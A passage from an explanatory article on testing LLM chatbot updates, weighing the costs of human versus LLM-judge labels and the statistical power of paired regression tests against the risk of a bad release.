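The RAG checks looked for citation markers and expected words, so some answers marked as failures may have been true. Commey ran each case once, at temperature zero, on compressed versions of models that are now old, and wrote both the prompts and the tests. The results therefore can't be used to predict how generic rules will affect a current model. They do show that a prompt change can help one task and badly damage another. They also show that 30 cases are enough to detect a collapse in performance, though far too few to detect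 a 3-point decline.

### The cost of testing and the cost of a bad release

Commey puts the cost of judging 1,000 answers very roughly at $1,000 or more for people and $10–50 for an LLM judge. According to a press account of Protom's work, 科技行者's *当AI法官说谎时，谁来发现它？* (2026), the weaker of its two judges cost $0.39 for 1,200 answers and the stronger one $9.42. That many judgments would cover three runs of 200 questions on both of the shop's versions, and saving nine dollars hardly justifies choosing a judge that barely beats guessing.

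Human labels are the larger expense. At Commey's rough price, labeling one answer per question from each version would cost about $400. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and a bad release would get another 5% of them wrong, the labels might prevent 500 wrong answers in the first month, at less than a dollar each. With 100 questions a month, they might prevent only five, and the $400 would be hard to justify unless a single mistake could be very expensive, as in law or medicine.

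Testing won't prevent all of those errors. If about 9% of the results change between versions, as in the earlier example, a paired test with 200 questions would miss a 5-point drop about a third of the time. Holding back a good version also harms customers, who keep getting the errors it would have fixed.

Automatic labels look like less of a bargain once we account for how little information each one carries. At the same rough prices, the 5,000 judge labels in von Däniken and colleagues' experiment would cost $50–250, while 75 human labels would have provided as much information for about $75. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas for dividing a budget between human and judge labels, based on how well the judge's ratings predict human ones. A team needs a small labelled sample before it can use these formulas.

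For a minor wording change, the shop could reasonably run its regression suite with automatic checks and read the answers whose results changed. A new model or a rebuilt index affects every answer, so the case for using several hundred paired questions and fresh human labels is much stronger. The shop can also accept more uncertainty if it monitors the chatbot after release and can restore the old version within minutes.
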